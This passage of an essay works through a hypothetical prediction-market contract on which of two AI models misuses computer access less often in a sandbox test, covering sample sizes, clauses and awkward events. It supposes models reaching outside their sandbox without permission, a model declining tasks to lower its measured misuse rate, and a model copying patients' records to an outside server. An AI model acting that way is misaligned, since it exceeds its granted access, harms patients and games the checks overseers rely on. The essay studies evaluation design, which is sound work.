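The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of scenarios needed. The formula is rough for very small samples, so a careful tester would use somewhat more than 17 scenarios. At $2 a scenario, it would cost nearly half a million dollars to test both models and tell 3.1% from 3.3%, a difference of one misbehavior in every 500 of the hospital's tasks of that kind.

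Giving both models the same scenarios can reduce the number needed. The test then counts only the scenarios in which exactly one model misbehaves, like the paired test Kota used to compare groups of judges. Suppose A alone misbehaves in 0.6% of scenarios, B alone in 0.8%, and both in 2.5%. The rates are still 3.1% and 3.3%, but the test needs about 27,000 scenarios instead of 121,000, which is still 15 times as many as in Anthropic's sandbox test. It needs more if some scenarios are minor variations on one another, because these add less information than the formula assumes.

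A contract on which of two similarly aligned models, A or B, is more aligned needs a stated margin and a third outcome, "No clear difference". Without them, it would pay $1 on a difference that could easily reverse if the evaluator repeated the test. Paying both sides 50 cents for a near-tie is less informative than trading a separate contract on that outcome. With the split payment, a price of 55 cents for A could mean that traders expect a clear winner and give A a 55% chance, or that they give a near-tie a 90% chance and a clear win for A 10%.

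### The full contract

This version asks which of the two models will misuse its access to computers less often.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | Traders can buy "A by a clear margin", "B by a clear margin" or "No clear difference". The correct one pays $1 and the others pay nothing. |
| Versions | The contract covers the dated versions of A and B on public sale at noon UTC on 1 October, when trading opens. |
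| Settings | The evaluator publishes the system prompt, tools, test software and its version, level of reasoning effort and safeguards on 1 October. |
| Behaviour | A model misuses access if it uses, or tries to use, any file, password or connection outside its sandbox without the prompt's permission. Declining a task is not misuse. |
| Evaluator | A named laboratory runs the test. It has taken no money from either developer for three years. A named reserve takes over if it has not started by 10 December. |
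| Sampling | The laboratory seals 20,000 scenarios before 1 October and removes any that leak. Trading closes on 30 November, and a public lottery then picks 4,000. Each model gets each scenario once. |
| Grading | Computer logs identify every attempt to reach outside. Two people who don't know which model they are reading decide whether the prompt allowed it, and a third settles disagreements. |
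| Margin | The gap is B's misuse rate minus A's. A wins if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap is above 1 percentage point, and B wins if it is all below −1. |
| Ties | Any other valid result, including an exact tie, counts as "No clear difference". |
| Withdrawn models | If a developer withdraws its version, the laboratory tests a copy from the developer. If it has no copy by 15 December, the contract is void. |
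| Other void conditions | The contract is void if more than 2,000 scenarios leak, if fewer than 3,600 give valid results for both models, or if no result appears by 31 March. Traders then get their money back. |
| Revisions | The result is due on 31 December, and anyone may report errors for seven days before payment. Later corrections change nothing. |
| Trading ban | Staff and contractors of both developers, the laboratory, its reserve and the platform may not trade, and neither may graders or members of any of these people's households. |

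The settings clause is based on Stanford AIMS Lab's contest, which treats each combination of model, test program, program version and reasoning effort as a separate subject.

The contract doesn't need an AI judge because logs record most of the behaviour. If each model reaches outside its sandbox in a quarter of scenarios, people have to read only about 2,000 of the 8,000 transcripts. A contract on flattery or dishonesty would have no such log, so people or an AI judge would have to read every transcript.

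With the margin clause, the contract should rarely resolve to A or B by chance. If the true rates are both 3%, it almost always resolves to "No clear difference". If they are 3% for A and 4% for B, A wins only about 2.5% of the time. At 3% and 5.5%, A wins about 91% of the time. Near the cut-off, a single transcript could still switch the payout between A and "No clear difference", but no small error could switch it from A to B.

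### Five awkward events

Suppose A's developer releases an update on 20 October and moves all its customers to the new version. The contract still resolves, because it covers the version of 1 October. But the hospital can no longer buy that version, so the contract's price is less useful to the hospital. If the contract instead covered whatever the developer was selling under A's name, its price would stay relevant, but the developer would have two months to train the model for the test.

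A more serious problem is that B could go off sale on 5 December, for example because of an export order, and its developer might not provide a copy. Refunding traders seems fair if a government is responsible, but a developer that expects to lose could also refuse to provide a copy. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the test would show A winning, and B's developer would block the test in half of those cases. If traders are refunded when the test is blocked, A's contract is worth 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 43 cents, instead of 60. The platform could treat a refusal as a loss for B, but that would also penalise a developer that withdrew a model to protect its customers.

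Suppose instead that a contractor posts 1,500 of the sealed scenarios online in November. The laboratory removes them and draws from the other 18,500. Both model versions predate the leak, so neither can learn from it, but a developer could secretly adjust its safeguards. The leak would still affect trading, because anyone could run both models on the leaked scenarios and estimate the gap to within about 1.2 points. That would make the price more accurate, at the expense of traders who hadn't heard about the leak.

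The fourth event exposes a flaw in the contract's wording. B declines 1,200 of the 4,000 tasks and misuses access in 5.5% of those it attempts. Declining doesn't count as misuse, so its rate across all 4,000 tasks is 3.85%. If A attempts every task and has a rate of 3%, the contract resolves to "No clear difference". Counting only attempted tasks would make A the winner, but B could then lower its rate by declining the tasks where it is most likely to misuse access. Neither rule is obviously right, because declining a suspicious task can be the aligned thing to do. The contract could make a model lose if it declines more than a tenth of the tasks, which would test usefulness as well as honesty with passwords.

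Finally, a newspaper reports on 28 December that A copied patients' records from a real hospital to an outside server. Three days later, the laboratory's result puts A ahead by a clear margin. The contract pays A's backers, although few hospitals would now choose A. A clause letting the laboratory consider real incidents would prevent this payout, but traders would then have to predict how much weight the laboratory would give to one newspaper report.

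### What each rule costs

Astral Codex Ten records a new word, "rulescuck", for someone who predicts correctly but loses the bet on a technicality. A trader who bought B because she expected A to mishandle patients' records would fit that description. A looser contract might not have paid her either, because the result would have depended on the judge.

Some of these rules narrow the question more than others. Trading bans, sealed scenarios and a deadline for corrections make the result more certain and barely change what the contract measures. Fixing the versions and settings changes it more, but any useful comparison has to specify them. The behaviour clause changes it the most, because it replaces everything people mean by alignment with one kind of misconduct. Exempting declined tasks and leaving out incidents in real use narrow the contract further.

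How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose "A by a clear margin" has a 70% chance of paying if A is more careful with patients' records and a 10% chance if it isn't. If the price rises by 6 cents, traders have become about 10 percentage points more confident that A is more careful. For the broader claim that A treats patients better, the chances might be 45% and 35%. Traders would then have to become 60 points more confident to raise the price by the same 6 cents, so they have more likely only learned something about sandboxes.

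Many people who see the price will never read the clauses, so the title should leave out the word "aligned" and be "Which model will misuse computer access less often in a sandbox test?" Fewer people might trade the contract, but a newspaper that quoted the title would describe roughly what the traders had bet on.
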